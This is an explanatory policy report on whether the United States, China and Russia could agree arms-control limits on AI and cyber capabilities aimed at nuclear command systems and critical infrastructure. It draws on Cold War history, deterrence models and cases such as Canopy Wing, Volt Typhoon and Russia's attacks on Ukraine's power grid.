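# Prospects for arms control on AI aimed at nuclear command systems and critical infrastructure: the United States, China and Russia

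## Nuclear command systems, critical infrastructure and what arms control can limit

A nuclear command system consists of the people, sensors, procedures and communications a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send the order. Specialists call it NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications. Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would cripple civilian life or a country's ability to mobilise for war, such as power, water, transport, finance and telecommunications. The United States, China and Russia each have reasons to want the ability to disrupt a rival's NC3 and critical infrastructure, and artificial intelligence (AI) is becoming part of how they would do it.

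Arms control, in the broad sense, is any restraint on building, deploying or using a weapon that rivals agree on or mutually observe. Whether it could cover AI aimed at nuclear command systems and critical infrastructure depends on what each government would have to give up. For scale, Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimated that in January 2026 Russia had about 4,400 usable nuclear warheads, the United States 3,700 and China 620.

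### From warning sensor to launch crew

The United States publishes more about its nuclear command system than China or Russia does, so outsiders can follow how it works step by step. The system has perhaps 250 parts on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), and operating and modernising it will cost an estimated $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

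According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), the sequence starts with satellites, whose infrared sensors detect the heat of a large rocket engine almost at once. Ground stations process the signal and pass it to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and US Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces.

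Teams at NORAD and Strategic Command then assess the warning and tell their commanders how confident they are that an attack is under way. Radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts provide a second set of data roughly ten minutes after a launch. The Pentagon calls this double check "dual phenomenology", meaning that it uses two independent sources that work on different physical principles. For example, sunlight on clouds can cause a false alarm from an infrared satellite but not from a radar.

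If the warning still seems credible, duty officers bring increasingly senior people into a conference call, and eventually the president. If the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the Pentagon centre opens a formal "nuclear decision conference". A military aide who is always nearby carries the "football", a briefcase containing a short list of prepared strike plans. The president decides and needs nobody's consent. Analysts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose. Knight-Boyle points out that the president might therefore order a launch before the radars have added anything to the satellite warning.

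To order a nuclear strike, the president identifies himself with codes from a card called the "biscuit". The secretary of defense or another official would generally verify that the order came from the president, according to Brookings (2020). This check does not give the official a veto. The command centre then sends an Emergency Action Message to the crews of missile silos, submarines and bombers. If an attack has destroyed the fixed centres, aircraft take over. One type, the E-6B, can relay the order to submarines and launch land-based missiles itself.

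China's chain of command appears to be shorter. A US Air Force-sponsored study, cited in Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), concluded that a nuclear order would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission, the top military leadership, to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands that run conventional campaigns. China keeps most of its warheads apart from their missiles, which would delay their launch, but it is also acquiring the means to react quickly. Kristensen and Korda cite a Pentagon assessment that Chinese satellites can detect an incoming intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Ground radars would then probably confirm the detection. Russia's system, like the American one, relies on two independent kinds of detection.

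Software already does much of the work between the sensor and the leader: it merges satellite and radar data, tracks missiles and estimates where they will land. AI has entered mostly at the edges. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, divides nuclear command into five functions:

- force management, which includes training and maintenance
- planning
- situation monitoring
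- decision-making
- force direction, which means carrying the decision out

Kristensen and Korda assume that AI's main role today is in predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring of nuclear forces, all of which fall under force management or situation monitoring. Saalman's survey of official, technical and press reports suggests a similar role in the United States, where AI may be helping with diagnostics on communications equipment. For China, the survey suggests a use closer to the warning step, in radars and early-warning platforms.

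Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command systems or formal decision procedures. The other two accounts differ from his less than they appear to, because software that predicts when a radio terminal will fail is very different from software that advises a president. None of the three accounts reports AI making the decision or sending the order. All three countries are highly secretive, so this finding rests only on public evidence.

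The boundary is also likely to move. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", with a human still in the loop. Shanahan worries more about AI outside the formal system, for example in intelligence analysis. Such AI could shape what leaders believe about an attack without their knowing it was used.

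### Second strike, counterforce and stability

Deterrence between nuclear powers depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Submarines at sea and missiles on mobile launchers are the most likely to survive such an attack because they are hard to find. But retaliation also requires a working command system, since surviving missiles are useless if the launch order never reaches them.

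Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear forces and their command rather than its cities. Planning for it is routine. Greg Weaver, a former US Joint Staff official, told Knight-Boyle that planners maintain a strike option against Russian missile silos. If Russia dismantles silos, planners remove them from the target list, and if it builds new ones, they may add them.

Counterforce is usually intended for damage limitation, which means reducing the harm an enemy's nuclear weapons could do in a war. Missile defence is another way to do this.

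Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power gains by striking first or has to fear that a rival would. It conflicts with damage limitation, because whatever protects one country from a rival's weapons also weakens the rival's ability to retaliate. In a 2018 report discussed by Saalman, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University in Beijing argued that AI can upset this stability by making a country's retaliation less credible, even if it doesn't destroy the country's ability to retaliate. They thought the problem could be solved, for example by strengthening silos to withstand a first strike.

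Entanglement, the sharing of satellites, radars or networks between nuclear and conventional missions, complicates all of this because an attack on one mission also hits the other. The US Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites, for instance, carry communications for both nuclear and conventional forces. An enemy who disabled them to win a conventional battle would also disable a channel for nuclear orders.

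### Stealing information, holding access and disrupting

Attacks through computer networks vary in degree, and a limit on one kind need not cover the others. An intruder in a power company's network may copy the engineering drawings and leave, which is espionage. The intruder may gain and keep hidden access in peacetime so that someone can disrupt the network in a crisis or war, which is called pre-positioning. Or the intruder may open the breakers and cut power to a city, which is disruption.

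Military organisations distinguish between gathering information and disrupting systems. In a statement to the US Senate in April 2026, Rudd, the head of US Cyber Command, praised his staff for combining "cyber effects and intelligence" in the American operation in Venezuela. In military usage, "effects" means making something stop working or work wrongly.

The same distinctions apply to nuclear command. A state might read a rival's messages to learn how its forces would respond to an attack, keep a dormant foothold in the network that carries those messages, or block them. Only blocking them stops an order from getting through. The foothold matters for arms control because it does no visible damage but makes a sudden disruption possible.

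### The forms arms control takes

Restraint can apply at different points in a weapon's life. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes these points, from access to the underlying technology to use in war. The table gives a historical example of each form of restraint relevant here and illustrates what an AI equivalent might look like.

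| Form | Historical example | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on development | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No state builds AI designed to disable nuclear command networks |
| Cap on numbers | Washington Naval Treaty, 1922, on large warships | A ceiling on the computing power a military devotes to such attacks |
| Limit on deployment | Outer Space Treaty, 1967, which keeps nuclear weapons out of orbit | No AI agents inside a rival's networks in peacetime |
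| Limit on use | Geneva Gas Protocol, 1925 | No AI-enabled attacks on nuclear command, even in war |
| Unspoken restraint | US and Soviet restraint on anti-satellite weapons | Each side leaves the other's nuclear command alone while the other does the same |

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. The naval treaty also had no provision for verification (checking that other parties are keeping an agreement), but a battleship under construction is hard to hide. The Outer Space Treaty has held so far, although US officials worry that Russia is developing a space-based nuclear capability. The last treaty capping American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, New START, expired in February 2026.

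Fear of retaliation was a large part of why states obeyed the Gas Protocol. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would stop binding them if an enemy broke it. Nazi Germany murdered people with gas on a vast scale, but never used it against powers that could retaliate in kind. The United States and the Soviet Union held back on anti-satellite weapons without a written agreement. CNAS counts this as tacit restraint, which states reach through actions and signals. The restraint was only partial, since both countries had tested such weapons.

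CNAS concludes from cases like these that whether states want to limit a weapon depends most on its military value. Whether the limit then works depends on a clear line between what it allows and forbids, on the parties' ability to comply and verify compliance, and on how few parties it needs. Its legal form makes little difference. Rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances but not others did badly. Early limits on submarine warfare and aerial bombing, for example, both collapsed in wartime. AI aimed at command systems and infrastructure does well on only one of these tests: an agreement among three governments would cover the main rivals. Soldiers knew what "no gas" meant, but a clear line is much harder to draw for AI, because "no AI" could rule out anything from an autonomous hacking tool to a spam filter.

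Governments can also take steps that don't limit any weapons. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile test, that makes misunderstanding less likely. A human-control pledge is a promise that people, not AI, will make a given military decision, especially the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### AI in one's own command and AI aimed at a rival's

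CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) divides the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons into three parts: AI in nuclear command, AI's effect on the nuclear balance, and the entanglement of AI-enabled conventional systems with nuclear risks. For arms control, it is simpler and more useful to distinguish AI in a state's own command system from AI aimed at another state's.

A state gives up little by accepting a rule about AI in its own nuclear command. Leaders already have good reasons to keep a machine from launching nuclear weapons, since a mistaken launch could bring retaliation against their own country, and few want to hand over their most important power. The Biden administration committed in 2022 to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions, so when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision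 to use nuclear weapons, the American side was restating its own policy.

Commitments that require little of states can still be vague. States broadly agree on human control over nuclear decisions but have no common account of what it means in practice, according to SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*. Saalman notes that in November 2025 China returned to looser wording about human control of "relevant weapons systems", without singling out nuclear ones. States would also have to give up more if a rule extended beyond the launch decision to warning and decision support, where Strategic Command wants AI for its speed.

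A rule limiting AI aimed at a rival's nuclear command systems would require a state to give up a military option. Shanahan's example is AI that could reliably find mobile missile launchers or submerged submarines. The country that owns those forces would lose confidence in its second strike, and both sides might feel more pressure to strike first. For the country searching for them, though, the same AI is a means of damage limitation. AI that could break into a command network, or keep hidden access to a power grid, also benefits the side that holds it, while most of the danger falls at first on someone else. A government would want something of equal value in return for giving up such a capability.

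Secrecy widens the difference. CNAS's 2022 study observes that a rival probably could not tell whether a state was keeping to limits on AI in its own nuclear command. Cheating on such limits would endanger the cheating state along with everyone else, but secretly keeping an AI tool for attacking a rival's command would give a state an advantage over a rival that had kept its word.

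## Why nuclear powers target each other's command systems

A country that wants to limit the damage from a rival's nuclear weapons can destroy them on the ground, shoot them down in flight or stop the launch order from reaching them. Blocking the order appeals to planners because one command network serves many weapons. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) calls nuclear command a "particularly attractive counterforce target" because disrupting it weakens an arsenal without destroying each missile.

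An attacker could blind the warning satellites, corrupt the data on its way to leaders, jam or fake their orders, or bomb the bunkers they use. American officials have long known that their network was a weak point. In 1979 a task group from Strategic Air Command, which then ran the country's bombers and land-based missiles, called its warning and communications systems "fragile" and open to jamming and sabotage. Faulty components, loose circuits and a training tape loaded into the live system by mistake all caused false alarms at NORAD. Gartzke and Lindsay infer that a skilled intruder could in principle cause such failures on purpose. They add that this would take a great deal of intelligence and planning, and that NORAD caught its own mistakes.

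### A gamble on one order

Suppose a country has 600 warheads, about as many as China, and a rival's first strike destroys 540 of them. The rival has also attacked the command network, so there is only a 50% chance that the launch order reaches the crews of the 60 surviving warheads. On average, 30 warheads are launched in reply, but the actual number is either 60, if the order gets through, or zero, if it doesn't.

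An attack on command with a 50% chance of stopping all 60 warheads, and otherwise stopping none, would let through 30 on average. A missile defence that gave each warhead a separate 50% chance of getting through would have the same average, but between 23 and 37 would arrive about 95% of the time. A leader who believed nuclear war was already certain might prefer to attack command, because 30 warheads would be almost as ruinous as 60 and the attack offers at least a chance that none arrive. A leader who could still avoid the war would, by attacking, accept a 50% chance that all 60 arrive.

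The defender can improve the odds that a launch order gets through by adding backup channels, like the American relay aircraft. If the order can travel by four independent routes, and the attacker has a 50% chance of blocking each, the chance of blocking all four is about 6%. But if all four routes share software, a single flaw in it could raise that chance back to 50%.

Blocking a launch order may also only delay it. Gartzke and Lindsay point out that a blinded enemy would eventually recover and would hurry to restore its ability to launch, now expecting the worst. Its engineers would also learn how the attack had worked. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that disrupting command makes military sense only alongside a strike on the weapons themselves. In the example, a few hours of disruption might give the attacker time to find and destroy some of the remaining 60.

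### Cold War plans and Canopy Wing

American planners listed Soviet nuclear command centres among the "time urgent" targets to be hit early, along with air defences and missile and air bases, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a Washington research group that publishes declassified records. If intelligence showed that Moscow was preparing a surprise attack, top American commanders wanted the option of striking its nuclear forces and command first.

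Soviet officers studied the same problem, at least for the battlefield. *Warfare Against Enemy Radioelectronic Means During the Initial Nuclear Strike*, by Ratts, a general in the technical services, appeared in a secret Soviet military journal in 1963, and the CIA translated it in 1976. It examines how to attack an enemy's electronic systems during the opening nuclear strike by a front, a Soviet formation of several armies. Because the article covers a regional campaign, it is weak evidence about Soviet plans to attack the American president's links to missiles and submarines.

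The best-known case is Canopy Wing, a secret American programme of the early 1980s. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, describe it as an electronic warfare programme to interfere with Soviet command, including control of long-range nuclear forces. Their account relies on East German intelligence sources. Gartzke and Lindsay report that an East German officer obtained classified documents on the programme, allegedly from a source inside NATO. The measures in those documents included:

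- short-circuiting communications and weapons systems with microscopic carbon fibres
- jamming communications just before an attack, "thereby rendering a counterattack impossible"
- destroying hardened command bunkers with precision-guided weapons
- using computer-simulated voices to replace real orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines

The plan combined jamming, deception and bombing. Gartzke and Lindsay believe its purpose was to support a NATO first strike by crippling Soviet retaliation and limiting the damage from any surviving forces. They also call the known details "sketchy". The documents give a good idea of what American planners wanted, but don't show how much of it existed or whether it would have worked.

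Washington had a strong reason to keep the programme secret. Green and Long explain that the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, and may have done so for their long-range nuclear forces in the mid-1980s. The United States had already lost an advantage this way at sea. In the 1960s it was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, until a spy ring revealed this to the Soviets and they responded. The Americans took years to recover some of the ability.

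*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2019) generalises from the Cold War that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when someone else could duplicate it and when the rival may not be able to counter it. Canopy Wing was a poor candidate for disclosure because the countermeasures looked cheap. Arms control negotiators would face the same problem. A government that describes its hidden way into a command network may destroy the value of that access, whereas one that offers to scrap a missile still has the missile if talks fail.

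The secret reached the Warsaw Pact anyway. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, quotes officials there as saying that the programme "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines". The Soviet leadership already feared a "decapitation" strike, a surprise attack on the leaders and their command. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* describes one response, Project RYaN, in which Soviet and East German intelligence tried to detect preparations for a Western first strike. A KGB catalogue from 1984–85 listed 292 possible indicators, including activity in the White House parking lot, and the Wilson Center reports that hundreds of KGB officers worked on the project. Moscow's fear of losing its command led it to build a large organisation to look for signs of attack, and that organisation could misread what it saw.

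### Current doctrine

No government publishes its list of nuclear command targets, so outsiders have to rely on general statements and on known weapons and operations. Klare (2020), in *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies*, found that American, Russian and Chinese doctrine all emphasise non-nuclear attacks on an enemy's radars, missile batteries and command centres at the start of a war. Most of these sites serve conventional forces, but some also house parts of the nuclear command system or support both conventional and nuclear forces.

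Klare's finding means that the United States, China and Russia all have ordinary military reasons to attack sites and satellites on which nuclear command partly depends, but not that all three plan to disable nuclear command. They keep the option of attacking these sites and satellites even though Washington and Moscow have both warned that attacks on nuclear command could bring a nuclear reply.

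More is known about the United States. Lindsay describes a long American commitment to counterforce, which shows in the weapons the country buys, how it deploys them and how it plans to fight. American operations against other countries' weapons programmes are further evidence of this commitment. The first well-known example was Stuxnet, malicious software that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment. The United States may also have used cyber and electronic attacks to disrupt North Korean missiles before launch. Neither target was the command system of a major nuclear power, but Gartzke and Lindsay think it "reasonable to assume" that the United States has added cyber operations to the methods it planned under Canopy Wing.

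Public evidence on China concerns a broader strategy than attacking command systems. *Deterring or Spiralling?* (Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto, 2025) cites research that China has looked for technologies that would give its conventional weapons strategic effects, in the hope of deterring an American nuclear attack. For Russia, analysts mostly reason from what its forces would need in a war with NATO. For example, Russian missiles would have to get past American defences in Europe, which use warning from satellites.

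### Can a first strike disarm a nuclear power?

Attacking an enemy's command system is more tempting if a first strike can destroy most of the enemy's nuclear weapons. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press argued that this was becoming easier because more accurate weapons and better remote sensing had undercut the hardened silos and concealment that countries had relied on for decades. AI-assisted tracking of missiles and submarines would continue this trend. Lieber and Press concluded that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal.

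Long and Green's *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2014) found that the United States had considerable success tracking submarines and mobile missiles during and after the Cold War. It concluded that these forces had been far more vulnerable than most analysts believed.

Sceptics reply that an attacker needs near-perfect results. Suppose a country keeps its weapons on 100 launchers, and the attacker has a 98% chance of destroying each one. On average, two launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is about 13% (0.98^100). The 13% figure assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently, but in a real war a single intelligence error could save a whole group of launchers. Two surviving missiles could destroy two cities. Gartzke and Lindsay make the same point about a single missile reaching a capital.

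*Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, NIDS, describes an "optimistic" school of thought. It holds that even a vulnerable arsenal is a strong deterrent, because a small chance of nuclear retaliation is enough to put off an attacker.

A targeted country can respond by protecting its ability to strike back. Ellison and colleagues list five ways to do this: build more weapons, hide them, move them, harden them, or loosen central control so that they can be launched without the usual order. China has at least been building more. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, Lieber and Press (2023) expected its deployed force to grow from about 350 warheads to 700 within a few years. If a first strike destroyed 90% of the force, 35 warheads would survive out of 350, or 70 out of 700.

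The optimists are probably right that no sane leader would start a war over a modest dispute at these odds. But Lieber and Press better explain why governments keep paying for counterforce. Ellison and colleagues observe that policymakers, especially American leaders, dislike accepting vulnerability, and planners who expect war regardless will want to limit the damage. Nobody can test either view, because nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war with each other. Ellison and colleagues illustrate this with a retort from the American strategist Alain Enthoven, "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have."

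### Early launch and delegated authority

Threatening a rival's command system can endanger the country that makes the threat. Leaders who fear losing the ability to retaliate have a reason to launch early, while their orders can still get through. Gartzke and Lindsay cite Stephen Cimbala, who worried that such leaders might strike first instead of waiting to absorb an attack. In a crisis, a sudden failure of warning screens or communications could look like the start of an attack.

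Gartzke and Lindsay agree that this could happen but don't think it is inevitable. Leaders who discover that an enemy has penetrated their command system learn that they are weaker than they thought, and they might decide to compromise. Their choice would depend on how much time they had, how badly they expected to fare if they waited, and whether they trusted the enemy to stop. An American president would have only minutes to decide, which leaves little time for a reassuring message.

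A government can also prepare for the loss of its command by authorizing others to launch if its leaders cannot give the order. President Eisenhower gave some American commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, and stressed to his defence secretary the need for "the utmost discretion" in using it. Delegation makes a decapitation strike less useful, because killing the leader no longer prevents retaliation, but it also increases the number of people who can decide to launch.

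Lindsay describes this as a conflict between "always" and "never". Nuclear weapons should always work when the legitimate authority orders their use, and never without that order. Anything that lets a weapon fire without orders from the top helps ensure "always" but makes "never" harder to ensure. An attacker who threatens a rival's command pushes that rival towards "always", and then faces a greater danger of launch by mistake.

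*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), a wargame study of cyber attacks on nuclear command, found that players who knew their command was vulnerable tended to delegate launch authority in advance or automate it, which the study treats as a path to accidental nuclear use. Players in a wargame don't bear the consequences of their choices, so the result is better evidence that people find these steps tempting than of how often real leaders would take them.

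### Escalation through entanglement

An attacker might also damage nuclear command while trying to win a conventional war. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton 2018) examines the entangled systems that non-nuclear weapons can increasingly threaten. Many of these systems are in space or far from any likely battlefield. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton 2019) adds that the United States and either China or Russia might attack each other's systems only to gain an advantage in conventional fighting.

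Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* describes a hypothetical war in Europe in which American early-warning satellites detect Russian non-nuclear missiles and give local missile defences time to prepare. Russia attacks the satellites so that more of its missiles get through. But the same satellites give the first warning of a nuclear attack on the United States, minutes ahead of the ground radars. Officials in Washington would have to decide whether Russia was trying to win a battle in Europe or preparing a nuclear strike.

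*Escalation through Entanglement* identifies three ways in which such an attack could lead to nuclear use:

- **Crisis instability:** a country fears that it is about to lose its nuclear forces or the ability to command them, so it uses them first.
- **Misinterpreted warning:** a country mistakes an attack with a conventional purpose for preparation for a nuclear one.
- **Damage-limitation window:** a country fears that further attacks will leave it unable to limit the damage of a nuclear war, so it acts while it still can.

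The last of these can operate even if everyone understands the attacker's intentions. American officials might believe that Russia attacked the satellites only to help its missiles reach targets in Europe, and still worry about facing a later nuclear attack without them. A country could feel this pressure even if its own second strike were completely safe.

No war between major nuclear powers has tested this scenario. Its first step, an attack on the other side's communications and sensors, is the most plausible because each side would have an obvious military reason to do it. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) judged that new technology was making such attacks both more likely and more effective. It recommended that the Pentagon consider the danger when it buys weapons, plans wars and manages crises. A government that followed this advice might have to avoid attacking some useful conventional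 targets.

### Hidden attacks and different beliefs

Gartzke and Lindsay worry more about damage the victim can't see than about the visible damage that begins Acton's scenario. They start from the idea that, unusually, a country can show its nuclear weapons to an enemy without making them much less dangerous. The Soviet Union paraded missiles through Red Square and let American satellites watch its bases. The enemy learned what it would suffer in a war, so both sides had a similar idea of how one would end.

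Cyber attacks depend on secrecy. Stuxnet took years to develop, but engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. An attacker who has broken into a rival's command network therefore can't prove it without risking the loss of that access. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the "cyber commitment problem".

In the earlier example, the defender would believe it could answer a first strike with 60 warheads. The attacker, confident that it had blocked the order, would expect none. Both might then refuse to back down in a crisis. The defender would take risks it would have avoided if it had known about the intrusion, and the attacker couldn't warn the defender without giving up the advantage.

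Gartzke and Lindsay set out six possible results, depending on whether the attacker has really broken in and on what the defender knows:

| What the defender knows | No break-in | Real break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Detects nothing | Deterrence holds | Greatest risk of war, because the two sides hold different beliefs |
| Detects a break-in but can't fix it | The attacker can bluff, or the defender launches early | The attacker can coerce the defender, or the defender launches early |
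| Detects a break-in and believes it has fixed it | Hostility spirals after a false alarm | Hostility spirals because the defender has seen what the attacker intended |

Even finding and removing an intruder from a command network can worsen relations, because the defender may not be able to tell whether the intruder was spying or preparing to disable the network. The two often require the same methods.

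A simple calculation shows how much confidence an attacker would need. *A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar* treats the crisis as a game of chicken, in which each side either stands firm or submits. The best result for each side is to win (*w*), followed by mutual compromise (*c*), submitting alone (*s*) and disaster (*d*), when both stand firm. If the two sides value these results equally, one equilibrium has each standing firm with this probability:

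(*w* − *c*) / (*w* − *c* + *s* − *d*)

Suppose winning is worth 1, compromise 0, submission −1 and nuclear disaster −100. A side then gains by standing firm only if it thinks there is less than a 1% chance that its rival will stand firm too.

Suppose one side has secretly attacked the other's command system, with a 50% chance that the rival can't launch. Suppose also that success would turn disaster into victory. The attacker can then accept a chance of about 2% that the rival will stand firm, twice the risk it would accept without the attack. But if the rival is certain to stand firm, the attacker should still back down unless it is more than 98% sure that its cyber attack has worked. These numbers are only illustrative. An attack with realistic odds makes a cautious leader slightly bolder, but a leader who wrongly believes that the attack is certain to work may go all the way to war.

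An attacker could easily acquire such false confidence. Engineers can test a missile on a range, but Lindsay notes that almost every cyber operation needs custom work for its target, and an attacker can't rehearse on a rival's live nuclear command system without risking discovery. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* also found that overconfidence was the greater danger in its wargame, where players who trusted their cyber weapons too much pursued more aggressive counterforce campaigns.

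The danger also varies between pairs of countries. Gartzke and Lindsay thought in 2016 that the United States and Russia were relatively stable, because each would find it hard to break into the other's command system undetected. They were more worried about the United States and China, where they saw a bigger gap in skill. China's arsenal has more than doubled since then, which makes a disarming strike harder but doesn't help Beijing detect an intruder in its command network.

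## Why they keep hidden access to each other's power, water and communications

Governments publish almost nothing about intrusions into nuclear command networks, but there is much public evidence of intrusions into power companies, water utilities and telephone networks. The United States accuses China of gaining access to all three in advance so that it can disrupt them later. Russia has used its access to Ukraine's grid to cut off electricity. In 2019, American officials told the *New York Times* that the United States had placed code in Russia's grid.

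### What the access is for

One purpose is to slow an enemy's mobilisation. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would have to move aircraft, ships, fuel and troops across the Pacific, relying on ports, railways and telephone networks that mostly belong to civilian companies. Disrupting them could delay American forces by hours or days. Demarest (2024) reported in *Volt Typhoon hacks likely to inspire copycats, CNMF's Mahlock says* that attacks on water and food delivery, health care and defence contractors could also hamper a US military response.

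A government can also use access to threaten civilians. American leaders, for example, might hesitate to defend Taiwan if they expected blackouts at home. Finally, a government can hold access in reserve so that, if a rival attacked its grid, it could attack the rival's grid in return without bombing a power station.

| Purpose | Likely targets | Who needs to know about the access beforehand | When the state would use it |
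|---|---|---|---|
| Slow mobilisation | Ports, railways and telephone networks near bases | Only the attacker | In the first hours of a war |
| Threaten civilians | Power and water in large cities | The rival's leaders | Ideally never |
| Hold a reply in reserve | Whatever matches the rival's attack | The rival's leaders, if the reply is also meant to deter | After the rival attacks |

These purposes conflict. A threat influences only people who know about it, but a rival who learns of an intrusion can remove it. Suppose an attacker has access to 50 utilities and loses a fifth of what remains each year, as companies replace equipment and find intruders. After five years it can still get into about 16. If it announces a threat at the start, and the search that follows raises the yearly loss to a half, it will have one or two left after the same five years.

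An attacker can try to avoid this by revealing that it has access but not where. The rival's leaders then have reason to worry but don't know which networks to clean. But they may conclude that the attacker is bluffing, which is the commitment problem that Gartzke and Lindsay described for nuclear command.

Using hidden access for one purpose can also undermine another. A state that cuts the power on the first day of a war can no longer threaten to do it, and engineers will soon close the route it used. An attack meant to slow down a port may also black out the surrounding city, and the government there might take it for the start of a campaign against civilians. Before any attack, the defender can't easily tell which purpose an intruder has in mind, since hidden access to a water utility near a naval base, for example, would suit all three.

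### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the United States says works for the Chinese state. The group began breaking into systems on the US mainland and Guam in mid-2021, according to *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026). Guam is an American territory in the western Pacific whose air and naval bases would matter in a war over Taiwan. In May 2023 Microsoft concluded, with medium confidence, that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a crisis.

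American agencies were more certain by February 2024, when the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its American and allied partners issued the advisory *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*. They had confirmed break-ins at communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and judged with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical services. The group had kept access to some networks for at least five years, which would put its first intrusions about two years before Bamber and Shelley's date.

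The agencies inferred the group's purpose from its behaviour. Its choice of targets didn't fit ordinary espionage, and some victims were small organisations that served larger ones or important locations. Once inside, the intruders did little except study the network and steal passwords. They returned to the same organisations over several years, apparently to keep their stolen passwords up to date. In one case they had reached a control system and could have moved to a second.

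This evidence is circumstantial but fairly strong, because it is hard to see why anyone would keep passwords to a small utility up to date for years without expecting to need them. The group may well be spying too. In April 2026, American and allied agencies warned that Volt Typhoon and similar groups used hijacked home and office devices to spy and steal data (Bloomberg Government, *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices*, 2026).

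The group has proved difficult to remove. The United States disrupted one network of hijacked routers that the group used to hide its activity, but Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, still found the group active in American utilities through 2025. The Record reported that Dragos's chief executive, Rob Lee, said there were compromised sites in the United States and other NATO countries that "we will never find".

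In October 2026, *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reported that the group had used another hidden network to get into hundreds of critical infrastructure networks. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a three-year operation and cited sources who said that it had also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities, though "affected" need not mean that anything stopped working. Two months earlier, federal authorities had disrupted a China-backed campaign whose targets included the Energy Department and power companies, according to court records cited in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026).

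None of these accounts reports that Volt Typhoon has cut off anyone's power or water. If the American assessment is right, the group's aim in peacetime is to keep its access hidden and unused.

China denies the accusation, although its officials reportedly came close to acknowledging the intrusions at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024. Earlier that year its foreign ministry said that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware gang with no state sponsor. China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center accused American agencies of inventing the threat to win bigger budgets.

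Beijing accuses Washington of similar conduct. In April 2025, police in Harbin named three people they said worked for the US National Security Agency (NSA), and accused the agency of attacking energy, transport, water and communications organisations in the surrounding province. That October, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps the country's official time, and said that interference there could disrupt communications, finance and power. Washington has not confirmed either operation.

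### Russian attacks on Ukraine's grid

Russia's record in Ukraine better shows what such access can do. On 23 December 2015, attackers cut the power at three regional electricity companies within half an hour of each other. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which draws on American investigators' interviews with the companies. The attackers also erased data and disabled equipment, apparently to slow the repairs. They had broken into three other organisations without disrupting their work.

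The blackout lasted up to six hours in some areas, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine*. The attackers also flooded the companies' telephone lines so that customers couldn't report the outage. A second attack, in December 2016, blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour.

The next successful attack came during the full-scale war. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) attributes it to Sandworm, a group linked to Russian military intelligence. The intruders probably entered the network in June 2022 and waited until 10 October, when Russia was also firing missiles at Ukrainian cities and power plants. The outage lasted less than a day, according to SC Media. Russia's missiles did far more damage to the grid, and John Hultquist, an analyst at the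 security company Mandiant, thought the attackers mainly wanted a psychological effect.

The United States formally attributed the 2015 attack to Russian state hackers. Russia has denied responsibility for the attacks on Ukraine's grid.

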